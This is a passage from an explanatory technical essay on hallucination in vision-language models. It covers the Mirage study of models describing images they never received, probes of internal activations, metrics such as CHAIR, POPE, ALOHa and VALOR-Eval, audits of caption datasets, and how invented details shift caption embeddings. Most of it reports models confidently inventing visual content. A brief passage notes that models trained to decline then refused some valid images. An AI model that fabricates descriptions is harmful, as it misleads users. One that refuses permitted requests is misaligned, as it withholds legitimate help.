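Asking a model about an image without attaching one is the clearest way to show what it can write from text alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays and retinal photographs to license plates, birds and floor plans. They sent the questions without images to models including GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They call a response a mirage when the model describes the missing image without expressing doubt.

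On average, the models did this more than 60% of the time. The University of Virginia's *mirage lesson plan* gives individual rates from the study's chart, including 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The companies' consumer apps produced fewer mirages than the programming interface, but adding a line stating that the message had one attachment removed most of this advantage.

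The rates depend on an automated judge, GPT-5, which counted a response as a mirage if it mentioned neither a missing image nor uncertainty. An evasive answer that described nothing could therefore have counted too. But the printed examples are clearly descriptions. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate reading "BYR 3342" and a crowd of exactly ninety-eight people. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with the appropriate anatomical detail.

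Invented details can also be biased in a consistent direction. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying any image, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named a disease far more often, and heart attacks, melanoma and carcinoma came up frequently. When asked for a diagnosis, the model evidently favors answers that differ from what an average patient's scan would show.

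The study also tested four of the models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, on six standard visual benchmarks with the images and video removed. MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME test general understanding, while VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM cover medicine and microscopy. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

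These percentages overstate how much the models can infer from the text, because they include lucky guesses. The VQA-RAD questions were all yes-or-no, so random guessing would get about half of them right. But chance can't explain how a text-only model of 3 billion parameters, trained on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark without the images, beat the leading vision models on that benchmark and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

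When GPT-5.1 was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy was lower in most categories on three benchmarks than when it received only the question. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that models work differently when they proceed as if an image were there, but acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism.

Later studies found similar rates. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models on 19,004 samples from ten fields and found mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) extended the test to blank images and to real images of the wrong thing, and found rates of 45.0% to 88.2% across ten base models. Training on examples where the right response was to decline lowered the rates to between 2.9% and 18.1%, but the models then also declined to answer about some valid images.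 This fits the argument about incentives, since the models had to learn that declining was an acceptable answer.

The instruction "describe this image in detail" implies that there is an image, as the test questions do. If a file fails to load in a captioning pipeline, the model may still write an ordinary-looking caption, which then gets an ordinary-looking embedding. A program can prevent this by checking that each image loaded correctly, but someone reading the captions afterward may have no way to tell that an image was missing.

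### What probes can detect inside a model

A model that produces mirages without an image may also ignore images it does have. Its answer alone can't show whether it does, so in *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked at internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. They used simple classifiers, called probes, to try to predict from these numbers whether a response is mirage-like.

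They labeled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and non-mirage if the model said it needed an image when it had none. To keep the probes from learning which topics produce mirages, they paraphrased each question four times and looked for pairs of versions about the same image that received different labels.

In two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, linear probes trained on these pairs detected the difference better than chance. On radiology questions, probes on the main stream of activations were right 75% and 72% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier given only the words of the responses was right about 62% and 59% of the time. Probes given the change in activations between the runs with and without the image reached 97% and 96%, which is partly expected because the labels come from comparing those two runs.

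The probes found no signal in the image encoder or the projector. For the paired questions, this is partly due to the design, because both questions in a pair concern the same image and the encoder processes the image separately from the question. The signal they detected must therefore arise in the language model, where the image and the question are combined.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text. In the other, it forms an internal representation of absent visual content and answers from that. Their evidence is that the probes performed better on radiology questions, whose wording contains few clues, than on questions with more informative text. They present this as a hypothesis and did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed. If they are right, removing textual clues from training data would reduce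 only the first kind.

### Why confident wording is a poor guide

A caption doesn't show the probabilities behind its words, so "a fork" looks the same whether the captioner gave it 0.45 or 0.99. The captioner selects words that express doubt, such as "perhaps", in the same way it selects "fork". They appear where such words usually appear in its training text or where training has rewarded them, which is not necessarily where the visual evidence is weak. In the long caption of the girl, "perhaps" is attached to the shared meal, while the caption mentions the man without qualification.

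Precise detail is also a poor sign that a caption is true. The count of ninety-eight people in the missing crowd photograph is more precise than most honest estimates would be. Asadi and colleagues report no noticeable differences between the visual descriptions that models wrote with images and those they wrote without. They judged this by reading the outputs themselves, and a blinded comparison would be stronger evidence, but the result fits the fact that the same network produces both kinds of description, with the same stylistic tendencies.

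The model has more useful internal signals, including the token probabilities, the log-ratios and the activations that the probes use. Some researchers already use token confidence to give doubtful words less weight in training. But most caption datasets keep only the finished text, so an embedder that processes it has no access to these signals. Anyone using the probabilities would also need to check them against real images first. Kalai and colleagues note that GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely after the first stage of training but less closely after reinforcement learning.

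### Why inventions suit the scene

These causes make many inventions systematic in the sense defined earlier, meaning that their probability varies with features of the image. Suppose a photograph shows a blurred coat on a chair, and the visual evidence favors "coat" over "man" by 2 to 1. In a kitchen, the caption's text so far might favor "man" by 3 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 3 to 2 for "man", so the captioner describes a man who isn't there. In a garden, with the same blurred shape and the same encoder, the text might favor neither word, so the odds stay at 2 to 1 for "coat" and the caption is correct.

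Using a second captioner may not cancel such errors, because captioners that learn from similar text can share a prior. For almost every model that Rohrbach and colleagues tested, the dining table was the object most often invented. Models are less likely to share an error when no answer is clearly the most common in the text they learned from. When asked to name the celestial object in a missing picture, three models answered Saturn, Mars and the Moon. Even then, the set of likely answers is limited. The 200 repeated diagnoses leaned toward disease overall, although any single answer was unpredictable.

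Differences in image quality can create false patterns in captions. If the older photographs in an archive are blurrier, a captioner will rely more on its language prior when it describes them, and may mention forks that aren't there. An analyst who counts the forks in captions by decade could then wrongly conclude that families used to set the table more formally.

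## Measuring how much of a caption is invented

An analyst needs to know how many of the forks mentioned in the captions are in the images before relying on a count of forks by decade. This requires a record of what each image contains and a rule for comparing the caption with it. Researchers use different records and rules, so two published hallucination rates may not be comparable.

### Counting invented objects

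The best-known measure is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = invented objects ÷ objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions

To compute them, a program makes each word singular and looks it up in a list of synonyms for COCO's 80 kinds of object. "Player" counts as a person, and a special rule keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as real if COCO's annotators outlined it in the image or if a human caption of the image mentions it. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because human captions leave out many objects, and the annotators outlined only dining tables, while people also write "table" for a coffee table.

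The table shows CHAIR scores for two captions of the girl at the table and two of a woman on the phone, whose photograph comes from Rohrbach and colleagues' paper. Each kind of object counts once per caption, and the girl's photograph is assumed to contain a bowl but no fork or couch.

| Caption | COCO objects mentioned | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| Girl, human caption | person, dining table, sandwich | none |
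| Girl, ShareGPT4V caption | person, dining table, sandwich, bowl, fork, couch | fork, couch |
| Woman, first captioner | person, cell phone, bench | bench |
| Woman, second captioner | person, cell phone | none |

Three of the 14 objects are invented, so CHAIRᵢ is 21.4%. Two of the four captions contain at least one invented object, so CHAIRₛ is 50%. Some researchers calculate a rate for each caption and then average the rates, which gives 16.7% here.

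The last column omits the man on the couch because COCO has a single category for people. "Girl" and "man" both count as "person", and the photograph does contain a person, so CHAIR flags the couch but not the man. It also ignores the green shirt, the cozy kitchen, the striped tablecloth and the family setting, because none of them is among COCO's 80 object categories.

CHAIR can miss more of the invented objects in captions from models with larger vocabularies. In *VALOR-EVAL*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) re-annotated 20 COCO images and measured how many invented objects CHAIR found, with a penalty for false alarms. On this measure, CHAIR scored 30% for captions from LLaVA-1.5 and only 5.9% for those from GPT-4V. Twenty images is a small sample, but the result suggests that a low CHAIR score doesn't prove a captioner is accurate.

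### Asking yes-or-no questions

CHAIR scores also change with the wording of the prompt, so Li, Du and colleagues (2023) proposed a different test, the POPE benchmark, in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. The model answers questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions concern objects that are there. The absent objects come from three sets: random objects, objects common across the whole dataset, and "adversarial" objects that often appear alongside those in the image. A fork would be a good adversarial object for the girl's photograph.

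Researchers usually report the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the model's yes answers that are right) and recall R (the share of the real objects it confirms) as 2PR/(P + R). A model that always answers yes has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. Some early models did little better, such as the original LLaVA, which answered yes to 95% of the questions in the random set and scored 68.7%. *H-POPE* (2024) extends the questions to attributes, including attributes that belong to a different object in the same picture.

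POPE tests a model's answers, not its captions. Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024) point out in *ALOHa* that POPE estimates how prone a model is to hallucination but cannot find the errors in a particular caption. A captioner could correctly deny that there is a man in the girl's photograph when asked, and still add him near the end of a long description. This is why the retraining by Xu and colleagues could improve POPE accuracy while barely improving long descriptions.

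Even the method used to read a model's yes-or-no answers can change its benchmark score. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) examines a shortcut that compares the model's scores for the lowercase tokens "yes" and "no" instead of reading its answer. LLaVA-1.5 never produced either token in 9,000 questions, because it starts its answers with capitalized versions that include a leading space. On the adversarial questions, the shortcut turned 924 of the model's 1,644 no answers into yes and cut F1 from 82.2% to 76.1%.

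Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed six papers, five of which reported improvements in adversarial POPE scores smaller than that difference. None of the six states how it read the models' answers. The improvements may still be real, since a paper that read the answers the same way before and after would have a fair comparison. But a gap of a few points between two papers' POPE scores is weak evidence that one model hallucinates less than the other.

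### Checking free text

Newer measures use a language model to extract objects from the caption, which removes the limit of 80 objects. In Petryk and colleagues' ALOHa, a language model lists the objects in the caption and in the human reference captions, and an object detector adds the objects it finds in the image to the reference list. A text embedder converts each phrase into a vector, and an algorithm then pairs the caption's objects with the reference objects to maximize total similarity. An object with no close match is probably invented, and the caption's overall score is that of its worst-matched object.

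This could let ALOHa flag the man as invented, since the girl in the caption would pair with the girl in the references and leave him without a good match. But if the detector adds a generic "person" to the references, the man could pair with that instead. ALOHa also skips objects that a caption mentions only tentatively.

Petryk and colleagues compared ALOHa and CHAIR on 400 captions that experts had checked. ALOHa correctly identified an error in 20.3% of the faulty captions, against 6.7% for CHAIR. The test was hard partly because it included wrong verbs and relations, which neither measure is designed to find. On captions in which someone had swapped one COCO object for another, CHAIR located 79% of the errors and ALOHa 40%. With objects from outside COCO, ALOHa located 45.2% and CHAIR 14.4%.

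ALOHa's main weakness is that it depends on good reference captions. If no human caption mentions the girl's clothing, the phrase "green shirt" gets a poor match even if she is wearing one. The scores can also change if the language model changes, so later researchers may be unable to reproduce them.

Other measures check statements as well as objects. FaithScore breaks a text into small statements and tests each against the image, so it can cover attributes and relations. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison of methods, it is one of several that measure accuracy but ignore what a caption leaves out. Their own VALOR-Eval measures both. GPT-4 extracts the features that a caption mentions and matches them to a list that people made for the image:

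Faithfulness = caption features with a match ÷ all caption features

Coverage = listed features that the caption mentions ÷ all listed features

Faithfulness and coverage correspond to caption precision and recall. A vaguer term, such as "clothes" for a dress, counts toward faithfulness but not coverage. The scores for one captioner's output had correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 with human judgments. But a true detail missing from the human list counts as unfaithful, much as it would in ALOHa.

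Measuring both faithfulness and coverage shows a trade-off between them. Among ten models, Emu2 had the highest average faithfulness, 75.0%, and the lowest coverage, 8.1%. GPT-4V had the highest coverage, 28.0%, but its faithfulness was only 54.6%. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) warn that a captioner trained to lower its CHAIR score can do so just by mentioning fewer objects. They use the F1 of object precision and recall instead.

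A combined score can hide whether a caption omits objects or invents them. Suppose the girl's photograph contains five COCO objects: a person, a table, a sandwich, a bowl and a cup. The human caption names three of them and invents nothing, for an F1 of 0.75. The long caption names four and invents two, for an F1 of 0.73. The scores are almost equal, but the first caption would be much better for counting forks, and the second would be better for finding bowls.

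### An audit of three caption datasets

Training captions can be far less accurate than a single example suggests. In *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) audited 1,000 captions from each of several datasets. GPT-4o split each caption into visual details and judged whether each detail was true. The datasets included Recap-DataComp-1B, which consists of generated descriptions of web images; CapsFusion, which merges short generated captions with the original web text; and Hunyuan-Recap100M, the team's own dataset, generated by a captioner they trained to invent less.

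The last column of the table shows the share of clean captions we would expect if errors were independent. If each detail has probability h of being invented and every caption has n details, a caption is clean with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. For Recap-DataComp-1B, this is 0.751 to the power 6.95, or about 14%.

| Dataset | Details per caption | Details invented | Clean captions | Clean if independent |
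|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 6.95 | 24.9% | 29.7% | 14% |
| CapsFusion | 2.58 | 14% | 72.3% | 68% |
| Hunyuan-Recap100M | 8.1 | 4.2% | 77.9% | 71% |

Two datasets can be similar on one of the measured rates and very different on the other. A detail in CapsFusion is more than three times as likely to be false as one in the Hunyuan dataset, but the two have similar shares of clean captions because CapsFusion's captions contain fewer details. Multiplying the share of false details by the number of details per caption gives about 0.36 invented details per caption for CapsFusion, 0.34 for Hunyuan and 1.7 for Recap-DataComp-1B.

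In all three datasets, more captions are clean than expected under independence. With 1,000 captions, sampling error on the clean share is up to about three percentage points either way, so the small gap for CapsFusion is the least certain. The gap for Recap-DataComp-1B is much too large to be due to chance.

One explanation is that errors cluster, because some images are harder than others and one invention can lead to another. The other is that captions differ in length. Suppose half the captions in Recap-DataComp-1B had two details and half had twelve, with every detail equally likely to be false. About 56% of the short captions and 3% of the long ones would have no false details, or 30% overall, which matches the audit. If the split were four and ten details, the overall figure would be only 19%. Lengths would have to differ extremely to explain the whole gap, so some clustering seems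 likely. Checking this would require the counts for each caption rather than the published averages.

If errors cluster in some captions, removing the worst captions would remove much of the invented content. It would also remove the images that are hardest to caption, which may differ from the rest in ways that matter for later analysis.

The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4o was the judge. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models tell true caption sentences from false ones. GPT-4o scored 65.9 on average, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect judge scores 100. The model did worse on its own captions than on most others. This could favor the Hunyuan dataset, because its captioner learned partly from captions that GPT-4o drafted and people corrected. Mickus and colleagues found that another model, Gemma 3, missed many hallucinations that people marked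 and reported others that people didn't see.

The ranking of the datasets is more reliable than the rates. Zhang and colleagues also ran their captioner on the images used in the other two datasets, and GPT-4o judged 5.4% to 5.6% of the details to be invented, so easier images don't explain the low rate. The bias toward familiar captions would have to be very strong to lower a rate of about 25% to near 5%.

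### Does more detail mean more invention?

Hirota and colleagues compared four sets of captions for COCO training images and concluded that more descriptive captions contain more hallucination. Recall here is the share of an image's objects that the caption mentions.

| Captions | Average length in tokens | Recall | CHAIRᵢ | CHAIRₛ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (human) | 11.3 | 42.6% | 0% | 0% |
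| CapsFusion | 16.9 | 44.6% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| FuseCap | 39.8 | 59.4% | 4.0% | 9.2% |
| ShareGPT4V | 166.1 | 61.7% | 5.7% | 20.7% |

A straight line relating CHAIRₛ to recall accounts for 80% of the variation in CHAIRₛ (R² = 0.80). But the human-written COCO captions score zero by construction, because CHAIR treats any object that a human caption mentions as real, even if the person who wrote it made a mistake. A fairer test would compare each human caption with the outlined objects and the other human captions of the same image. Without the COCO captions, R² falls to 0.69, and the three remaining points are too few to establish a trend.

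CHAIRₛ also rises with caption length, even if accuracy per object stays the same. If each object mentioned has an independent 5% chance of being invented, about 10% of captions that mention two objects will contain an invention, compared with 40% of captions that mention ten. CHAIRᵢ avoids this problem, and it also rises across the four sets. However, each set comes from a different method, so the cause could be the method rather than the level of detail.

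Comparing the same model under different prompts removes that difficulty. Li and colleagues asked five models for "a short caption" of COCO images and then for "a brief description". LLaVA's average length rose from 64 to 91 words, and its CHAIRᵢ rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. mPLUG-Owl's average length rose from 36 to 99 words, and its CHAIRᵢ from 14.8% to 30.2%. Two other models also wrote more, and their CHAIRᵢ rose too. The fifth, InstructBLIP, wrote about eight words either way, and its CHAIRᵢ hardly changed. So when these 2023 models wrote longer captions, both the number and the share of invented objects increased.

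Caption length did not reliably predict which model was more accurate. Under the second prompt, MiniGPT-4 wrote the longest captions, at 116 words, but its CHAIRᵢ was 9.2%, half that of MultiModal-GPT, which wrote 46 words. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger audit. The Hunyuan captions averaged 103 words and had the lowest hallucination rate of the three datasets, while those in Recap-DataComp-1B averaged 49 words and had the highest.

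Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, found no clear relation between caption length and hallucination rate. They had two captioners write longer descriptions for images that came with short ones from the web. For 1,000 images, GPT-4o listed the objects in each text and judged three times whether each object was in the picture.

| Text | Words | Objects | Hallucination rate |
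|---|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 10 | 2.1 | 18.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 118 | 6.5 | 17.0% |
| Share-Captioner | 154 | 6.5 | 19.7% |

The web text differs from the captioners' output in more than length. People wrote it for other purposes, and it can name things that matter to the story behind a photograph but aren't visible in it. The result therefore doesn't contradict the prompt experiment. It shows that replacing short web text with long captions need not raise the hallucination rate, although the number of invented objects goes up. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 0.4 invented objects per web description and 1.1 to 1.3 per generated caption.

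The studies suggest that pushing one captioner to write more tends to make each object it mentions less reliable, while a better captioner can write more and still be more accurate. For someone using captions as data, the number of inventions may matter more than the rate, because a search for "fork" can return a false match from any caption that invents one, however many true details surround it.

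### Where captions fail

HalDec-Bench gives the most detailed measurements, because people checked its captions sentence by sentence. Saito and colleagues collected captions from ten captioners, using COCO photographs and web images chosen for variety. Annotators labeled each sentence correct, incorrect or unknown. They used "unknown" for details that were too small to see or not visible at all, such as a smell, and the published rates exclude those sentences. When the researchers rechecked 539 sentences, they agreed with 97% of the labels.

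| Captioner | Release | Sentences with an error | Sentences per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share-Captioner | November 2023 | 26.6% | 8.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (72B) | January 2024 | 19.1% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 8.2% | 6.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 14.8% | 7.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.5% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 7.6% | 5.0 |

These rates are per sentence, and a sentence with five true details and one false one counts as incorrect, so they aren't comparable with CHAIRᵢ or the audit's rates per detail. If errors were independent, about 26% of GPT-5's captions would contain at least one incorrect sentence. The true figure would be somewhat lower if errors cluster in the same captions. The two newest models date from 2025, and later captioners may well do better.

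Most of the captioners made more errors on illustrations and images with text, and fewer on buildings and scenery. For many of them, the most common errors were wrong attributes such as color or texture, which CHAIR would miss. Misread text was the least common error.

Errors were least common in the first sentence, which usually gives an overview, and most common in the second to fourth, where the details begin. They became rarer again after the sixth, where captions often end with general remarks. This is some evidence against the idea that inventions build up toward the end of a caption. The man on the couch is atypical because he appears in the eighth of nine sentences.

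### How well models find the errors

Saito and colleagues also tested 21 models as detectors, most of which scored each sentence from 0 to 100 for how well it fit the image. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, as a percentage. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average, 79.8, followed by GPT-5 with 77.9. TripletCLIP, a model of the CLIP type, got 52.0, barely above the 50 expected by chance, because of how such models embed a caption.

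The detectors did worst on sentences from the most accurate captioners. As a detector, Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.2 on sentences from Share-Captioner, 75.8 on those from GPT-5 and only 54.2 on its own. The best detector on Gemini 3 Pro's sentences, a version of Qwen3, scored 62.2. Strong captioners make mostly subtle errors, and models also tend to judge their own mistakes to be correct.

Detectors were poor at identifying wrong counts and directions, such as a person facing left instead of right. They also gave higher scores to sentences from the start of a caption, whether or not these were true, even though they received each sentence on its own. The incorrect sentences may have been hard to spot partly because they read naturally. When Saito and colleagues paired sentences with random images, Llama 4 assigned higher probabilities to the incorrect sentences than to the correct ones, which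 fits the earlier evidence that language priors produce many inventions.

Finding the exact words at fault is even harder. Even when told that a sentence contained an error, the best model tested had an average precision of only 24.2% in locating it. Nakada, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning*, trained models for this task on one-sentence video captions, and the best one marked 30.1% of the faulty passages exactly.

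Measuring a new captioner's hallucination rate requires people to check at least some of its output. If 6.5% of sentences are wrong, a random sample of 200 will contain about 13 errors, and the 95% margin of error will be about 3.4 percentage points. Checking 2,000 sentences would reduce the margin to about 1.1 points. It would be somewhat larger if several sentences came from each caption, because errors tend to cluster within captions.

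## How an invented detail changes a caption's embedding

An invented detail changes a caption's embedding, but often by less than a harmless change of wording would. This makes invented details hard for a program to detect from embeddings, which analysts often have for a whole collection before anyone has started the slow work of checking captions by hand.

### A simple model of the vector

Suppose a caption's vector is a weighted mixture of two parts:

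v = (1 − w)t + wh

Here t is the true content, h is the invented content, and w is its weight. The vectors t and h have unit length and are at right angles, which means the two contents have nothing in common. Real embedders don't build vectors this way, so the model is only a guide to the sizes involved.

The cosine similarity between the caption and its true content is

cos(v, t) = (1 − w) ÷ √((1 − w)² + w²).

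Now take two images with unrelated contents, such as the girl at the table and the freight train, and give both captions the same invented object. Their similarity would be 0 without the invention. With it, the similarity is

cos(v₁, v₂) = w² ÷ ((1 − w)² + w²).

| Weight of the invention (w) | Similarity to the true content | Similarity of two unrelated captions that share the invention |
|---|---|---|
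| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.31 |

The man on the couch takes up about one of the nine sentences in the long caption. If every sentence counted equally, w would be about 0.11, and the caption would still have a cosine of 0.99 with its true content.

A similarity of 0.06 between two captions is negligible, but an invented detail repeated across a collection can dominate the average of the captions' vectors. Suppose 100 captions of unrelated images each include the same invented man at w = 0.2. The true contents point in 100 different directions, so their average has a length of only 0.8/√100, or 0.08. The invented parts all point the same way, so their average has a length of 0.2. The average caption vector therefore has a cosine of 0.93 with the man's vector, although he is in none of the images and each caption's own cosine with his vector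 is only 0.24.

Analysts often subtract the average embedding from every caption's embedding before further analysis. If every caption contains the invented man with the same weight, this removes his contribution completely. If only half of them contain him, with a weight of 0.2, it leaves those captions with +0.1 in his direction and the others with −0.1, a difference that doesn't exist between the photographs. A captioner that adds men mostly to kitchens would produce this second pattern.

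The model also uses the same vector for a man whether he is real or invented, so mentioning him moves the caption's embedding in the same direction either way.

### Overlapping contents and unequal weights

The embeddings of real contents are rarely at right angles to one another. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, embedded the names of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and compared every pair. The average cosine was 0.59 and the lowest was 0.10. If every pair of contents in the simple model has a cosine of 0.59, a caption with w = 0.2 has a similarity of 0.98 to its true content instead of 0.97. Two captions with the same invention are then only 0.02 more similar than two captions with different inventions, instead of 0.06. For an encoder like this one, the simple model therefore overstates both how far an invention moves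 a caption from its true content and how much a shared invention raises the similarity of two captions. Inventions that suit the scene, such as a fork beside a sandwich, probably overlap with the true content even more than two random categories overlap with each other.

The weight w also depends on where the invented detail is in the caption. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* tested this by putting one to five copies of "This is a photo." in front of the first two sentences taken from detailed captions. Retrieval of the matching images got worse, even though the captions still fitted within the encoders' length limits. The pattern held across CLIP-type models, and the study also covered Google's later SigLIP and SigLIP2. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) found the same tendency in Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts longer texts. When the researchers cut captions into six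 segments and rearranged them, each segment was most useful for retrieval when it came first.

With such encoders, an invented man in the eighth of nine sentences contributes less than one-ninth of the vector, and one in the first sentence contributes more. This weighting gives some protection, because people who checked captions for HalDec-Bench found the fewest errors in first sentences, but the errors that do appear there have a larger effect.

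### What text embedders notice

Tests with small edits show that the distance between two texts depends little on truth. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with SONAR, a sentence embedder. Two long sentences about Fulbright grants are identical except that one has "may very well be available" where the other has "may be available". Their cosine similarity is 0.96. Negating one of them raises it to 0.98, although they now contradict each other. The harmless addition of "very well" lowers the similarity more than an invented detail at w = 0.2 does in the simple model.

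Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) made this comparison systematically in *Sentence Smith*. Their program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one element, and turns the graph back into a sentence, so that "The snake bites the tiger" might become "The tiger bites the snake". An embedder passes if it places the original closer to a true paraphrase, such as one in which a serpent bites a tiger, than to the altered sentence. The team tested 29 embedders on about 13,000 such triples. Two people checked 200 of the altered sentences and agreed that the meaning had changed in nearly all of them. The last column of the table adds the nearest equivalent in a caption.

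| Change | How often the altered sentence was at least as close | Similar fault in a caption |
|---|---|---|
| A word replaced by its opposite | 31% | Wrong attribute, such as a full glass called empty |
| A statement negated | 29% | Denial of something visible |
| Two roles swapped | 21% | Wrong relation |
| A detail removed | 10% | Omission |
| A word replaced by a broader one | 9% | Vagueness |

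CHAIR doesn't count wrong attributes or relations, but in this experiment they caused embedder errors two or three times as often as omissions did. None of the five changes adds a new object, such as a man, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the effect of inventing one.

The embedders' accuracy depended heavily on wording. On one set of sentences, whose true paraphrases reuse most of the original words, 20 of the 29 embedders scored above 0.9 on a combined measure of accuracy. On the other set, which has freer paraphrases, the best embedder scored 0.80 and the worst 0.34. Captions of one image by two different captioners are more like the freer paraphrases, because each captioner has its own style. This difference in style can easily hide an error in one of the captions.

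Training can make an embedder more sensitive to such changes. However, *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports that embedders generalize less well as search tools after being trained to notice changes in which word an adjective applies to, who does what to whom, and what a "not" covers. Most searches need texts on the right topic, and ignoring small differences helps find them.

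### Choosing the true caption for an image

A CLIP-type encoder can compare a caption with the image itself, so it has evidence that a text embedder lacks. In *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024) tested whether such encoders use that evidence. Their benchmark, OHD-Caps, has 500 test images from each of COCO, Flickr30K and the part of NoCaps whose objects are outside COCO's categories. Each image has one correct caption and 27 altered ones. In 21 of the altered captions, GPT-4 inserted one to three objects that are not in the image, using the same three types as POPE (random, common and adversarial). In the other six, it removed objects or altered details. The encoder passes if the correct caption has the highest similarity to the image.

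| Model | Correct caption came first |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 14.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 19.0% |
| SigLIP (SoViT-400m) | 39.6% |
| BLIP2 | 48.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, after training on altered captions | 82.5% |

The larger of the two original CLIP models was long a common vision encoder for captioners. SigLIP, a later encoder, did about twice as well but still failed on most images. BLIP2 had the best result without special training, but it used a component that judges an image and a text together instead of comparing their separate embeddings. All the models tested date from 2023 or earlier, so newer encoders could score higher.

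These accuracies look worse than they are because the correct caption must score higher than all 27 alternatives. If the comparisons were independent, an encoder that scored the correct caption higher in 94% of them would pass on only 19% of images. They aren't independent, since an image that is hard for one comparison is probably hard for the others, so the true rate for a single comparison is likely lower than 94%. An encoder with a 19% pass rate could still usually score the correct caption above a single caption that mentions an absent object.

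Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to contrastive training. The mismatched captions in a training batch usually describe very different pictures, so an encoder can reject them without learning fine detail. To test this, they trained CLIP further on 16,000 images, using altered captions as the mismatches. Accuracy rose to 82.5% for the small model and 88.8% for a large one, while average accuracy at recognizing objects in other datasets changed by a point or less. Training on only 160 images raised the large model's accuracy from about 20% to 60%.

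However, GPT-4 altered both the training and test captions using the same instructions, so the encoder may partly have learned how GPT-4 inserts objects. Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, found some evidence of this. The retrained encoder tended not to choose captions with added objects, but it sometimes chose captions with substituted ones. For a picture of a woman and two children with a tennis racquet, it chose a caption with two dogs and a frisbee. The original CLIP chose a caption that kept the children and the racquet but added a car and a chair.

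Oh and Hwang also showed that the original encoder has more information about absent objects than its score for a whole caption suggests. They scored each noun in the caption separately against the image and averaged these scores with the whole caption's score. With no further training, this raised the larger CLIP model's accuracy on OHD-Caps from 22.6% to 62.2% on COCO images and from 12.4% to 46.6% on NoCaps.

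An example with invented numbers shows why it helps to average a caption's score with the scores of its nouns. Suppose the true caption of the girl scores 0.300 against her photograph, and adding a fork raises the score to 0.305. The nouns "girl", "table" and "sandwich" score 0.24 each, and "fork" scores 0.16. The average for the true caption is (0.300 + 0.72)/4, or 0.255. The average with the fork is (0.305 + 0.72 + 0.16)/5, or 0.237, so the true caption now scores higher. The fork has a weight of 1 in the vector for "fork" but a smaller weight in the full caption's vector, which also represents everything else in the caption.

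Giving a metric human captions for comparison can also help it. In the FOIL test, a metric has to score a COCO caption above a copy in which one word has been replaced with a wrong one. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that two learned metrics did much worse on this test when they had the image but no human reference captions. A collection of a million captioned images normally has no such references.

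### One altered detail and the search rank

A changed detail also affects how well a caption identifies its image. Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, used CLIP to compare each caption with 5,000 COCO images and recorded the rank of the correct image, where 1 is best. In one experiment, they took 37 captions that a model had assembled from human ones, and checked by hand that these contained no hallucinations. GPT-4o-mini then changed one detail in each caption to make it incompatible with the original, and did this three times per caption.

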